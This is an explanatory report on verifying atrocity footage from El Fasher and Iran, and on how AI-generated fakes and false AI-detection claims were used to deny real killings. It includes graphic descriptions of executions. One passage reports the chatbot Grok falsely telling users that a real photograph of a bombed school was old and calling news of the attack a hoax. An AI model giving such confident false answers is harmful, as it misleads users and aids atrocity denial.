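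People in the city could record very little, while the RSF fighters had phones, internet connections and followers. Middle East Eye's *RSF fighters film themselves massacring Sudanese fleeing el-Fasher* reports that communications had been down for months, so outsiders could reach residents only through Starlink satellite internet, and that almost all contact ended when the city fell. RSF fighters also robbed a fleeing journalist of his phone, according to Arab News' *Will there be justice for Darfur after the latest Sudan atrocities?* (2025).

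A UN report held the RSF responsible for at least 6,000 deaths over two days, including 1,400 reported along escape routes from El Fasher. A UN fact-finding mission found the mass killings consistent with the markers of genocide. JURIST's *Amnesty International urges RSF commander to be removed from Sudan battlefield* (2026) summarises both findings.

### What the fighters posted

On the day of the capture, the RSF's media department published a speech in which its deputy leader, Abdulrahim Hamdan Dagalo, declared El Fasher safe. Within hours, the fighters' own clips began to appear. The BBC's *'Our job is only killing'* describes one in which men laugh as their pick-up truck passes a row of nine bodies. "Look at all this work. Look at this genocide," one man cheers.

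The most notorious of the fighters is Brigadier General Al-Fateh Abdullah Idris, who calls himself Abu Lulu. A TikTok account attributed to him had 144,300 followers. A video filmed on the outskirts of El Fasher in August 2025 shows him asking a captive about his ethnic identity and then shooting the man seven times at close range. The RSF promised to investigate. In October he appeared in several more execution videos. In one, he shoots a wounded man who is pleading for his life, though another fighter tries to intercede.

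The BBC translates his reply as "I will never have mercy. Our job is only killing." Middle East Eye translates him as saying he has "come just to kill". A court would want its own translation, but in both versions he states his purpose just before he fires. In the Al-Werfalli case, by contrast, the ICC judges had to infer some of the orders from a sweep of the hand.

Abu Lulu also boasted in a TikTok live stream that he had killed more than 2,000 people and lost count, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. The number is weak evidence because he had reason to exaggerate to an admiring audience. His promise to "do it again, starting from zero" would help a prosecutor more because it bears on intent.

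### How investigators placed the videos

Most of the clips show sand, scrub and few landmarks. The BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city* reports that its verification team could at first geolocate only one execution, in a university building. Reverse image searches found no copies of the Abu Lulu videos from before the weekend when the city fell, so they were probably not old footage, but the searches did not establish where Abu Lulu had been.

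The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit group that investigates abuses from open sources, helped the BBC locate one of these videos north-west of the city. CIR then published *Atrocities in El Fasher, North Darfur* (2025) in early November and the fuller *El Fasher* (2026) in February. Because the clips lacked landmarks, its researchers looked for the same people, vehicles and plants in different clips, so that locating one could help locate the others.

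They verified 15 videos of detainees filmed at three spots along the road north-west towards the town of Gurnei. By comparing clothes, belongings and physical features, they concluded that the videos showed the same group, or closely related groups that had merged. They estimated the group at more than 700 people, mostly men. A pro-RSF Telegram channel posted a clip from the first spot at 8:25 on the morning of 26 October, and the shadows in it fit that time. In a clip from the second spot, the group walks past vehicle tracks that are missing from a satellite image of 25 October but visible in one of 30 October. Someone in the clip mentions Sunday, and 26 October was the only Sunday between those dates. A satellite image taken on 26 October shows the group at the third spot.

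Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, an investigation with Sky News and Sudan War Monitor, used much the same method and also found the same people at different locations. Lighthouse, which also had sources on the ground and inside the RSF, concluded that the RSF later killed hundreds of the men. CIR worked from published material and could not determine what happened to them after the last video. The footage is therefore very strong evidence of mass detention, but the claim about the men's deaths depends on Lighthouse's sources.

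A second reconstruction complicated the picture. On 27 October RSF fighters posted videos of burning vehicles and bodies beside the berm, a sand barrier the RSF had built around the city. CIR counted more than 100 bodies there. A satellite image from the previous morning showed about 31 pick-ups and other vehicles near the airport, and 31 wrecks later lay at the berm. In November a pro-army account posted a video of armed men firing from behind the berm, in which a voice gives the date as Monday 27 October. CIR checked this by using the length of a tree's shadow and the tree's height to work out the sun's angle, which put the time at about seven in the morning. A Land Cruiser with widened wheels and a raised air intake appears in this video and, burnt out, in the RSF videos.

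CIR thinks the convoy belonged to fighters allied with the army, possibly accompanied by civilians, so some of the dead at the berm may have been killed in combat, which is not in itself a war crime. But most of the bodies wore civilian clothes, and several were women. This doubt doesn't affect the execution videos from the same place, because killing an unarmed captive is a war crime whether he is a soldier or a civilian. Five such videos show fighters shooting a total of 16 men, and Abu Lulu takes part in four of the videos. The man who filmed one video appears in another, shooting someone on the ground, so the matching produced a second suspect.

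### What satellite images add

Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab searched satellite images of El Fasher for signs of killing. Its analysts found clusters of objects the size of adult human bodies that were not in earlier images, and discoloured ground that they thought might be blood. Satellite images cannot show who killed someone, or even prove that a shape is a body, but the companies that take them record the date and place independently of either side in the war.

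At the university, video and satellite images support each other. One video shows a fighter shooting an elderly man who is sitting among bodies. Many accounts claimed that it came from the Saudi Hospital, but CIR matched the building to the university's Faculty of Medical Laboratory Science. Yale's analysts had found discoloration and new clusters around the university in a satellite image of 28 October. A pro-RSF account had also posted a video of fighters celebrating outside the same faculty building. Elsewhere in the city there were often only satellite images, and the BBC wrote that it could not independently confirm Yale's findings without footage from the ground.

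Satellite images could also reveal attempts to hide the evidence. In November the Yale analysts reported that objects consistent with bodies had disappeared from a site near the berm, and identified graves by the children's hospital. The BBC measured white shapes in the hospital's courtyard at 1.6 to 2 metres, consistent with bodies in burial shrouds.

### Commanders on camera

Much of the evidence about the RSF's leaders came from its official Telegram channel. In a single video from the channel, CIR identified six commanders at the captured army base, including Dagalo and Gedo Hamdan Ahmed, who led the RSF in North Darfur. Dagalo appeared again on 4 November in a video from the Saudi Hospital, where the World Health Organization had reported the killing of 460 people a week earlier. Vehicles in the video match those in a satellite image from the same day. CIR recognised another commander,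 Edres Kafuti, among the detainees' guards by comparing the footage with a video on his TikTok account.

In December, Britain sanctioned Abu Lulu, Dagalo, Ahmed and the field commander Tijani Ibrahim Moussa Mohamed (Murphy, 2025, *RSF commander linked by BBC Verify to Sudan massacre sanctioned in UK*). CIR had already identified all four on video.

For three of the four, the videos are stronger evidence of presence than of guilt. CIR considers it highly likely that the commanders at the base knew of the attacks on civilians. A criminal court would look for orders, radio traffic or subordinates willing to testify. According to The Independent, Abu Lulu once served as Dagalo's personal guard, so Dagalo probably knew what kind of man he was, but that does not prove Dagalo gave an order.

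The killers also chose what to film. UN experts described widespread sexual violence in El Fasher, but CIR found no footage of it, only warning signs such as the absence of women among most groups of detainees. CIR also verified no footage of the killings at the Saudi Hospital. Even when footage is authentic, what people say in it may be false. In one video, a fighter forces captives at gunpoint to say "we're all militants" before they are shot.

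### AI images, false captions and misread satellite pictures

With so few genuine pictures available, other material filled the gap. Fact-checkers found that only part of it came from AI.

| What people shared | What it was | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mother and child in a trench, facing the shadows of two gunmen | AI-generated | Creator's watermark; contradictory shadows |
| Mother and three children, supposedly threatened by the RSF | Real video, false caption | Online since 12 September; the men seem to be army soldiers |
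| Stains and "bodies" on Google Maps | Real images, misread | Pictures date from March 2024 |
| Execution "at the Saudi Hospital" | Real video of the massacre, wrong place | Building matched to the university |
| Women weeping and begging for help | AI-generated | Accounts that specialise in AI clips; detection software |

Khoubaib Ben Ziou, who calls himself a creative AI specialist, posted the trench clip on Instagram on 28 October. DW's *Fact check* (2025) states that he labelled it as AI-generated. Miller found in *Video Of Soldiers Menacing Mother And Child NOT Real Sudan Conflict Image* that Ben Ziou added the label only the next day, after the fact-checking site Lead Stories asked him about the clip. DW published a week later and probably saw the edited post.

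A Syrian influencer with more than 2.4 million Instagram followers then used the trench clip and the real September video in the same emotional appeal, making them easy to confuse. In the real video, the soldiers ask the woman where she is from and whether she has links to the RSF. She says that she belongs to the Zaghawa, a non-Arab people of Darfur, and that the RSF has arrested her husband. About 25 seconds in, an adult behind the camera reaches out and takes the little boy's hand, apparently to comfort him.

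The AI-generated videos of weeping women seem to have been made for profit. In *A Wave of AI-Generated Videos Surges Amid Sudan War*, Boufous (2025) traced one clip with over 30 million views to a TikTok account that until recently had mostly posted videos of toddlers and cats. In a week it had posted 21 videos about Sudan, only one of them labelled as AI.

The Google Maps pictures came from an amateur version of the Yale lab's method that left out the comparison with earlier images, on which Yale's finding depended. After the lab's findings became news, users zoomed in on the Sudanese countryside and found stains and rows of shapes, and one TikTok video about them drew nearly 10 million views. The EBU's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* reports that fact-checkers at the Belgian broadcaster VRT found the same discoloration in images from before the war and thought the shapes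 looked like animals.

None of these fact-checkers found that AI had generated any of the fighters' execution videos.

### How the RSF's supporters used the fakes

Early on, Tasis, the RSF-led political alliance, claimed that its enemies had fabricated many of the videos, saying, "If examined closely, this will become clear." Its spokesman, Alaa Al-Din Awad Naqd, argued in Citizen Digital's *The war in Sudan* that forces that had evacuated nearly 800,000 civilians from the city would not then attack civilians there. His argument concerns motive and does not address any particular video.

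In *The El-Fashir Disinformation War* (2025), Ahmed Eltigani Sidahmed, a founding leader of Tasis, claimed that Sky News Arabia and the research group Bellingcat had examined 37 pictures and videos and found that most were AI-generated, altered or taken from other countries. He concluded that the UN and four governments should withdraw their accusations.

No Bellingcat report with the title he cites seems to exist. Sky News Arabia is based in Abu Dhabi, capital of the United Arab Emirates, which denies accusations of arming the RSF. Even if the count is right, thirty-seven items cannot show what share of the pictures was fake, let alone that the berm and university videos were. Sidahmed himself says thousands of pictures were circulating, and fact-checkers usually pick the ones that look suspicious. Still, the deniers could claim the liar's dividend more easily than usual, because they could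 point to actual fakes about the same event.

The RSF's own conduct also contradicts the denial. Its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, admitted "violations" on 29 October, and the next day the RSF announced Abu Lulu's arrest. It would have had no reason to arrest him over fabricated videos.

The Sudanese journalist Yosra Sabir told Arab News that most of the footage from the first two days was authentic, and that the RSF then flooded the internet with AI content so that it could call the real crimes fake. Her claim about the RSF's role is plausible but unproven. The fact-checkers traced the trench clip to a man who presents himself as a video producer for Al Jazeera's website, and the weeping women to accounts that seem to have wanted clicks. RSF supporters did make AI images, but the ones CIR found celebrated the killer Abu Lulu, showing him as a copper statue and as the pilot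 of a travel company, and could not have been mistaken for evidence.

According to Middle East Eye, the Sudanese monitoring group Beam Reports found that other accounts had reposted unaltered pictures of RSF abuses in El Fasher but misattributed the abuses, calling them "Islamist violence against Christians".

### The ICC and the videos

The ICC has had jurisdiction over Darfur since the UN Security Council referred the situation to it in 2005. Soon after El Fasher fell, its prosecutors asked anyone with evidence to submit it. In January 2026, deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan told the Security Council that her office had concluded from video, audio and satellite data that war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place in El Fasher. Middle East Eye's *ICC investigating Sudan's RSF for 'mass criminality' during el-Fasher takeover* (2026) quotes her as saying that the videos show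 RSF members "celebrating direct executions and subsequently desecrating corpses".

This was the prosecution's assessment, and no judge had tested it. Khan added that her office was working out who was individually responsible, which suggests it was preparing to request warrants. A warrant might stay sealed for years, as the one for Al-Werfalli's associate Sneidel did.

Abu Lulu's detention went much as Al-Werfalli's had in Libya. The RSF released a carefully edited film of him entering a prison cell, which the BBC located on the outskirts of El Fasher. In May 2026, *Commander who was filmed killing civilians in Sudan is back in combat* (Levinson, Ramadane and Paravicini, 2026) cited nine sources who said he was free and fighting again. Two of them, an RSF commander and a Sudanese intelligence official, had seen him in the Kordofan region in March. Tasis denied he had been released. Amnesty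 International (2026) called on the RSF to remove him from the battlefield.

### Should a platform leave a killer's account online?

The case for removing Abu Lulu's account was strong because the account built his fame, and that fame rewarded the killing. Fighters made captives recite "Abu Lulu is my master" before shooting them. Dabanga's *Sudan's 'lion cubs'* describes later AI clips on TikTok that showed a child, who had become a mascot for RSF fighters, alongside Hemedti and Abu Lulu. The victims' families could also reasonably object to an audience of 144,300 for their relatives' deaths.

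The same account was a chronological record of a suspect's movements, companions, weapons and words. Kafuti's TikTok account disappeared too, and CIR does not know whether he or TikTok removed it. CIR had already archived the video that helped to identify him, and Lighthouse Reports had saved dozens of fighters' clips in the first days, but neither group could save videos it had not yet found.

TikTok removed the account that documented Abu Lulu's activities in October, after the BBC had asked the company for comment. TRT World reports that TikTok removed it for breaching the community guidelines. Neither report mentions whether TikTok kept the videos, and the company is not known to have said so publicly. The login records could matter as much as the videos, because it is still uncertain whether Abu Lulu ran the account himself or a media team ran it for him. TikTok's records might settle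 the question, as Facebook's did for the Myanmar military's pages. The live streams are at greater risk than ordinary posts, because they may survive only if TikTok or a viewer recorded them.

Journalists should save the whole account before they write to the company, because a request for comment can trigger a takedown.

El Obeid (2026) writes in *Sudan Wartime Online Propaganda* that Hemedti banned his soldiers from filming on the battlefield because of the gruesome images they had produced. If they obey, investigators will have fewer videos, though there may be just as many killings.

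Human Rights Watch points out that criminal investigations sometimes begin years after the crimes, when the posts are long gone. In an extreme case from Darfur, ICC judges convicted the former Janjaweed leader Ali Kushayb in October 2025, three weeks before El Fasher fell, of crimes committed in 2003 and 2004. With a similar delay, a court would not ask TikTok for Abu Lulu's records until the 2040s.

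## Iran in 2026: real images dismissed as AI

In El Fasher, the people who called real footage fake sided with the force that had carried out the killings. In Iran, both supporters and opponents of the government called real images fake. Government supporters said it in January 2026 about a picture of protesters killed by the security forces. From the end of February, some of the government's opponents said it about pictures of Iranians killed by American and Israeli air strikes.

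The protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran's bazaar demonstrated over the fall of the currency. On 8 January the authorities cut almost all internet and telephone connections, and the security forces did most of the killing that night and the next. Nobody has established the number of dead. The government's figure is 3,117, which the director of Iran Human Rights (IHRNGO), a group in Oslo, says has "no credibility whatsoever" (*Iran Protests Death Toll*). *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that by April the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the United States, had confirmed over 6,700 deaths and was investigating another 11,744 cases.

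Mahsa Alimardani works on AI and visual evidence at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Contacts in Shiraz sent her photographs of blood on the pavement that showed only the ground, because the photographers could not risk raising their phones. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest footage. Investigators therefore had very little to compare each picture with, and a fake could circulate longer before anyone could contradict it.

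### Placing and dating the Kahrizak videos

The best-known footage shows bodies at the forensic medicine centre in Kahrizak, south of Tehran, where families were searching for missing relatives. The first video appeared on 10 January, and the news agency AFP verified it, according to Euronews' *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (2026). A day later Vahid Online, an Iranian activist who publishes material that protesters send him, posted twelve more.

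Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* describes how journalists from a verification network of European public broadcasters checked this second batch. They began by trying to trace the source. Vahid Online told them that the sender had received the videos from a friend, so the videos had passed through at least two people before reaching the public. The journalists could not find out who had filmed them.

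They identified the location by comparing the building with an architectural rendering of the centre. A green logo on one of the body bags resembled that of Behesht-e-Zahra, Tehran's main cemetery. The Independent separately matched parts of the buildings to satellite images. The date came from a video of a monitor on which relatives could look through photographs of the dead, numbered "out of 250" and each dated 9 January.

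On 11 January state television showed scenes from the forensic centre, and a photograph that became public the next day matched the site in that report. The broadcaster's reporter blamed "rioters" for most of the killings but conceded that the majority of the dead were "normal people". State television therefore did not dispute that the bodies were there, only who had killed them, which video of a morgue cannot establish.

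Three more videos followed on 14 January. The journalists tied them to the earlier material through the brickwork of a wall, a blue sheet under the bodies, the cemetery's logo, and a bare tree in the same position beside a truck. An old clip and a new one both show a man in grey trousers and a dark jacket with lighter trim handling requests at the truck's doors, which suggests they were filmed on the same day. The network could not verify the sound, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) repeats Vahid Online's warning that it might have been altered. Any alteration may have protected whoever was filming, but a defence lawyer would ask about it.

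The BBC's verification team had counted about 186 bodies in one Kahrizak video and 178 in another when a source offered it photographs from inside the mortuary. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a member of the team, explains the checks in *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown* (2026), an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The team could distinguish 326 people in the 392 photographs, because the worst injured had been photographed from several angles to help relatives recognise them and some faces were beyond recognition.

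More than 100 of the photographs included handwritten notes dated 9 January. About 28 had a legible name, which the team looked for in online reports of deaths and burials. It had found five matches when it published and found more later. Sardarizadeh told CJR (*Shayan Sardarizadeh on Identifying the Victims of Iran's Deadly Protest Crackdown*, 2026) that the team also compared the room layout, tags and handwriting with those in six or seven videos from the same centre.

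The names are the strongest of these checks because a forger would have had to know who was about to be buried. Even if a forger had found names online before the BBC published, they would still have needed hundreds of consistent pictures of a room that very few people had seen.

One check drew on the government's own rebuttal. On 18 January state television broadcast a report called "An Autopsy of a Lie", in which a reporter explained the serial numbers on the body bags. The centre numbers bodies consecutively and restarts at one each year. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site run from Canada, collected the serial numbers visible in the broadcast and another from a video on social media.

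| Date | Serial number | Seen in | Bodies since the 7 January number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 11,607 | State television | – |
| 8 January | 11,773 | State television | 166 |
| 9 January | 12,166 | State television | 559 |
| 9 January | 12,554 | Social media video | 947 |

Factnameh (2026) concluded in *Factnameh Confirms At Least 950 Bodies in Just Two Days* that the centre had registered at least 947 bodies by the evening of 9 January. This total includes ordinary deaths. State television put the normal intake at 40 to 50 bodies a day, so subtracting two normal days leaves roughly 850. The starting number of 11,607 bodies by 7 January is also plausible, because it works out at about 40 a day if the count restarts with the Iranian year in March.

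The government's own broadcast already gives a count of 559, so the method does not depend on trusting Vahid Online, the BBC's source or any witness. The method cannot show how any of these people died, and it covers only one mortuary on two days.

### The fake morgue picture and the real mourner

AI-generated videos of the protests were also spreading. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks disinformation, found seven with about 3.5 million views in total. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. The most popular fake was probably a different video, which showed a night-time crowd holding up phone lights and had more than 60 million views on Instagram. Its creator said when she posted it that she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her. Many people who copied it dropped the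 AI label, according to DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026).

The blackout also distorted what fact-checkers could confirm. Farhad Souzanchi, Factnameh's editor, told DW that verifying a smuggled clip means matching it against other material, and there was hardly any. Pro-government rallies took place in the open, with state media and international photo agencies present, so pictures of them were easy to authenticate. Someone who believed only verified images would have seen large crowds supporting the government and relatively few opposing it.

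A widely shared picture of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated. Government supporters used it to cast doubt on a genuine photograph of a young woman mourning in the courtyard at Kahrizak. According to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026), pro-government accounts claimed that the genuine photograph was also AI-generated.

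France 24's journalists refuted the claim by working out where the woman had stood. A brown and beige wall behind her also appears in two videos they had already verified, and a white building in the background appears in a satellite image from the company Vantor. These details place her in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof. Other pictures, from different angles, show many bodies on the ground in the same courtyard.

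The government's supporters were reasoning badly, because one fake picture of a morgue does not show that another picture of it is fake. Their doubt was not entirely irrational, since a viewer who knows only that fakes of a place are circulating has some reason to trust the next picture of it a little less. The wall and the white building resolve that doubt because they are evidence independent of the fake.

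People who wanted to publicise the killings kept giving the government such material. In April Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator in the United States, posted an AI-generated image of people cleaning blood-soaked streets and presented it as the aftermath of the crackdown. Sardarizadeh pointed out that the Persian shop signs were nonsense and the bodies anatomically wrong, and Yakoby deleted the post. By then the image had been shared thousands of times across several platforms, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*. Cleaners did wash blood from streets in Tehran. One of Alimardani's contacts had watched them do it in her own neighbourhood, but she had no photographs.

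### Two videos that Instagram removed

While some people were calling genuine footage of the crackdown fake, Meta was removing some of it. In February 2026 an Instagram user posted a video of badly injured and apparently dead people in a Tehran hospital on 8 January. A second user posted a video from the morgues of Mashhad, in the north-east, showing victims from 9 January. Meta removed both videos, although their captions began with a warning in Farsi about distressing scenes and made clear that the users were drawing attention to the killings.

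The users appealed to the Oversight Board. The first, who identified as a professional journalist, accused Meta of "aiding in the erasure of history". The second wanted to help people still searching for a relative's body. After the board raised the appeals with Meta, the company accepted that it had been wrong and restored both posts behind a warning screen, for adults only.

Meta's rule forbids videos of dismemberment and visible innards in "non-medical contexts" but can allow posts that raise awareness. According to the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, Meta conceded that the captions met the awareness test and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. Anyone reading the captions could have noticed both points, so the mistakes did not arise from a borderline case.

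The board published its decision on 1 September, about seven months after the posts. It was a summary decision, a short form used when Meta has already admitted the error, and it sets no precedent. The board treats the two cases as further examples of overenforcement. The correction was useful to anyone collecting evidence, but it probably came too late for a family looking for a body in February.

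### The graves at Minab

On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. That day an attack destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. No one accepted responsibility in the first days, but *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) attributes the attack to the United States. The Iranian authorities had cut internet traffic to about 1 per cent of its usual level, so families in Minab could do little to answer what people abroad were writing about them.

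On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts from the Iranian opposition abroad falsely called it AI-generated, and a lawyer in India who supports the governing party falsely claimed it showed Indonesia during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News (2026) traced the photograph to Araghchi's post, found it on Reuters' site with a credit to an Iranian agency, and matched another picture of the same burial to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps.

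People had some reason to doubt the graves. The Iranian government has a long record of lying about deaths, and fake images about this attack circulated. A forensics expert consulted by Full Fact exposed one, an AI-generated burial scene that did not match the images of the graves released by state media. The Iranian embassy in Austria published another, of a blood-spattered schoolbag. But these fakes were not evidence against the photograph of the graves. Anyone could have located the burial in Minab as Alt News did, by comparing another picture of it with a map.

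Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X, added to the confusion. When users asked it whether a picture of the destroyed school was real, it wrongly answered that the picture was old and, for hours, called the news reports a hoax, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. The false story linked the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul. A likely reason for the error is that almost no fact-checks exist in the first hours after an attack. A study of four misinformation events in 2025, summarised by Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) in *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, found that Grok became more likely to answer correctly as fact-checks accumulated.

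Some denials also relied on older claims that did not involve AI. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026), which draws on Factnameh's monitoring, describes a trend of Persian-language social media users claiming that the government used "crisis actors" to play the victims of strikes on residential areas.

Palestinians had faced the same accusation earlier. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, but such text is common on mass-produced textiles. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a genuine photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, and others circulated the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were artificial. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the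 altered version kept circulating. In May 2025 critics of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American- and Israeli-backed aid operation, made a similar mistake when they dismissed a video of people cheering at one of its sites as AI-generated. The forensics expert Hany Farid found no signs of AI generation. Alimardani and Rigot, who describe all three cases, consider the video real footage used as propaganda.

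### Invented heatmaps

On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist for a state-affiliated news network, photographed the victims, and The Guardian and The Telegraph published the pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted them with coloured "heatmap" overlays and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that they were "very likely all AI-generated images".

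A heatmap colours each part of a picture according to a value that software computes, such as how much the noise there differs from the noise elsewhere. Whether the map means anything depends on what the software measured. In a forensic heatmap, a hot patch usually marks an area that someone may have altered.

*How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) includes two specialists' criticisms of the Niloofar overlays. Nikos Sarris, of the research group MeVer, said that the heatmaps' hot areas did not match any meaningful flaw. He added that detectors for AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture, while maps of suspicious patches come from older methods of finding local edits. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, thought that an AI system had generated the heatmaps. Their legend read "Low / High / Map".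 If Demir is right, the overlays did not show any measurement.

Kouchari answered by posting the original and edited versions of his pictures side by side. The people stood in the same positions in both, but the edited version was heavily processed. He wrote that even the raw photographs would not convince his accusers, and he later deleted the post, which had 615 likes. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

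anlen and Alimardani treat Vakili's pictures as independent corroboration. They are strong evidence, since it is hard to invent one scene consistently from two viewpoints. But both men's pictures went out through the same agencies, so a determined sceptic could still suspect a common source. Pictures from a foreign agency's photographer would have been better, but few foreign journalists could work in Tehran.

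### Error level analysis of a screenshot

On 9 March The New York Times published a photograph by Arash Khamooshi of a huge crowd in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei was the new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called the picture "manufactured" and "fabricated" and offered an error level analysis as evidence.

This technique looks for uneven compression. JPEG compresses an image by discarding fine detail in small square blocks. Each new save discards a little more, until further saving hardly changes the image. An analyst saves the suspect file once more at a known quality and maps how much each block changes. A face pasted in from another file may have a different compression history from its surroundings, so it may change by a different amount and stand out on the map.

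The method's results are easy to misread even with a good file, because sharp edges and busy textures change more than a clear sky does, whether or not anyone has edited them. The method is also poorly suited to testing claims that an image is AI-generated. A picture that a model produced in one piece has no pasted parts, and its blocks share the same history, so there may be nothing to find.

Silverman and Mantzarlis noticed that the institute had run at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post. To show the post, a phone or computer decompresses the photograph, resizes it and draws it next to the app's text and icons. The screenshot then records all of this as a new image. This removes most of the compression history that the method needs, and the crisp edges of the icons produce strong signals of their own.

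The account also posted a "normal map" of the same screenshot. 3D designers use normal maps to record which way each point of a surface faces, so that light falls on it correctly. When software makes one from a flat photograph, it turns differences in brightness into colours. The result looks technical but contains no information about whether an AI model generated the photograph.

The institute also objected to a "uniform noise texture across the crowd" and to evenly spaced flags, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. But thousands of people seen from a distance look fairly uniform, and in error level analysis, an unaltered photograph should show roughly the same error level throughout the crowd.

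The newspaper replied that the image was genuine and that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior". PolitiFact (2026) also found the photograph authentic. The institute deleted its posts calling the picture fabricated. Silverman wrote to the scientist publicly listed as the institute's co-founder and got no answer. Yakoby was among the commentators who had called the newspaper's decision to publish the photograph propaganda for the regime. A month later, Yakoby posted the fake picture of blood-soaked streets.

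### Manipulated agency photographs

In the same weeks, newsrooms discovered that they had published fakes from a supposedly reliable source. In early March the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs of Iran from its database because it suspected AI manipulation in some of them. The suspect pictures came from the Iranian agency SalamPix, which had supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed them on to ANP and several German picture agencies, which supplied the newsrooms.

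Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* that the Dutch broadcaster RTL had used three of the photographs. Der Spiegel had used one, as had DW, where Baig and Kietzmann work. DW removed all its SalamPix material and published corrections. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or told their customers to withdraw its pictures.

In one image, supposedly of a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car is not in any real language, and the walls and windows bulge. Another shows a gunman in black firing at protesters. His shoes do not match, and part of his right hand is missing. The caption gives the date as 8 January 2026, a night when security forces did shoot protesters. DW found these flaws by zooming in after it began to suspect the supplier. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of the year, so an editor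 is unlikely to examine every picture this closely.

German law generally lets news organisations rely on material from agencies they work with. This is sensible when the agency has checked the material, but here each company in the chain seems to have relied on the one before it. Abaca had also distributed Kouchari's photographs of Niloofar Square, so an Abaca credit could not prove that a picture was real. Although the accusers were right that a reputable agency could deliver a fake, Kouchari's photographs were real.

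ANP suspected only some of the 1,000 pictures it removed, so it may have removed genuine ones too. YouTube faced the same trade-off with whole channels in Syria, though a news agency can presumably restore a photograph more easily after checking it.

### How AI detectors work and what defeats them

Most detectors are classifiers, like the software platforms use to find violent videos, but trained on real and generated pictures. They learn to recognize traces that are usually too faint for people to see, such as patterns in the fine noise that cameras do not produce. The less a suspect file resembles the training examples, the less reliable the score.

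Another kind of tool looks for a watermark that the generator put into the picture. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE used Google's version, SynthID, to show that the embassy's picture of a bloodied schoolbag came from a Google model. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that a picture was AI-generated, but not finding it means much less, since other companies' models do not add Google's watermark.

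War footage rarely reaches analysts in good condition. Platforms compress it, which discards the fine detail where detectors look for traces, and screenshots resize and re-save the image. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS runs to connect journalists and human rights defenders with forensic specialists. In June 2025 the force received a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that someone had made by filming a monitor playing security camera footage. The video lacked metadata and many of the traces that detectors rely on. In another case, the force's detectors gave inconclusive results on a clip of a Russian politician because its resolution was too low.

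Many detectors also focus on faces, because early deepfakes put one person's face on another's body. These tools have little to analyze in images of an explosion, a fire or a street at night.

Analysts can assess whether a video is AI-generated even when it shows no face, as they did with a six-second clip from the June 2025 war. The clip, which Israel's foreign minister published, seemed to show an Israeli missile striking the gate of Evin prison in Tehran with great precision. DW found that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used the clip and then deleted it. The gate in the video was identical, down to small details, to one in a photograph several years old. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that forensic analysis pointed to AI and that the Rapid Response Force confirmed this. But the attack on the prison was real, and it killed visiting relatives, residents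 and commuters, none of whom appear in the clip.

Editing can also cause the opposite mistake, where a detector flags genuine material as AI. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video used as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a detail. The force's experts recognised these edits as ordinary annotations. Without their analysis, a party to the case could have presented the tool's result as proof of forgery.

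AI-assisted editing makes this harder, since ordinary photo software now uses AI to sharpen, smooth and fill in images. During the blackout, some people used AI to make real protest videos clearer and more dramatic. Sardarizadeh understood why but advised against it, since the software can change what a picture shows. A sharpened face may include details that the camera never recorded. Labeling such an image "AI" is accurate but misleads viewers about the event, because the person was really there.

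A denier needs only one wrong result. Wojciak and anlen give no error rates, so the following figures are invented. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine photographs, it would flag about 20 of the BBC's 392 mortuary pictures, and someone who wanted to discredit the leak could publish only those 20 results. If an accuser tried five such detectors on one genuine photograph, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one flagging it would be about 23 per cent.

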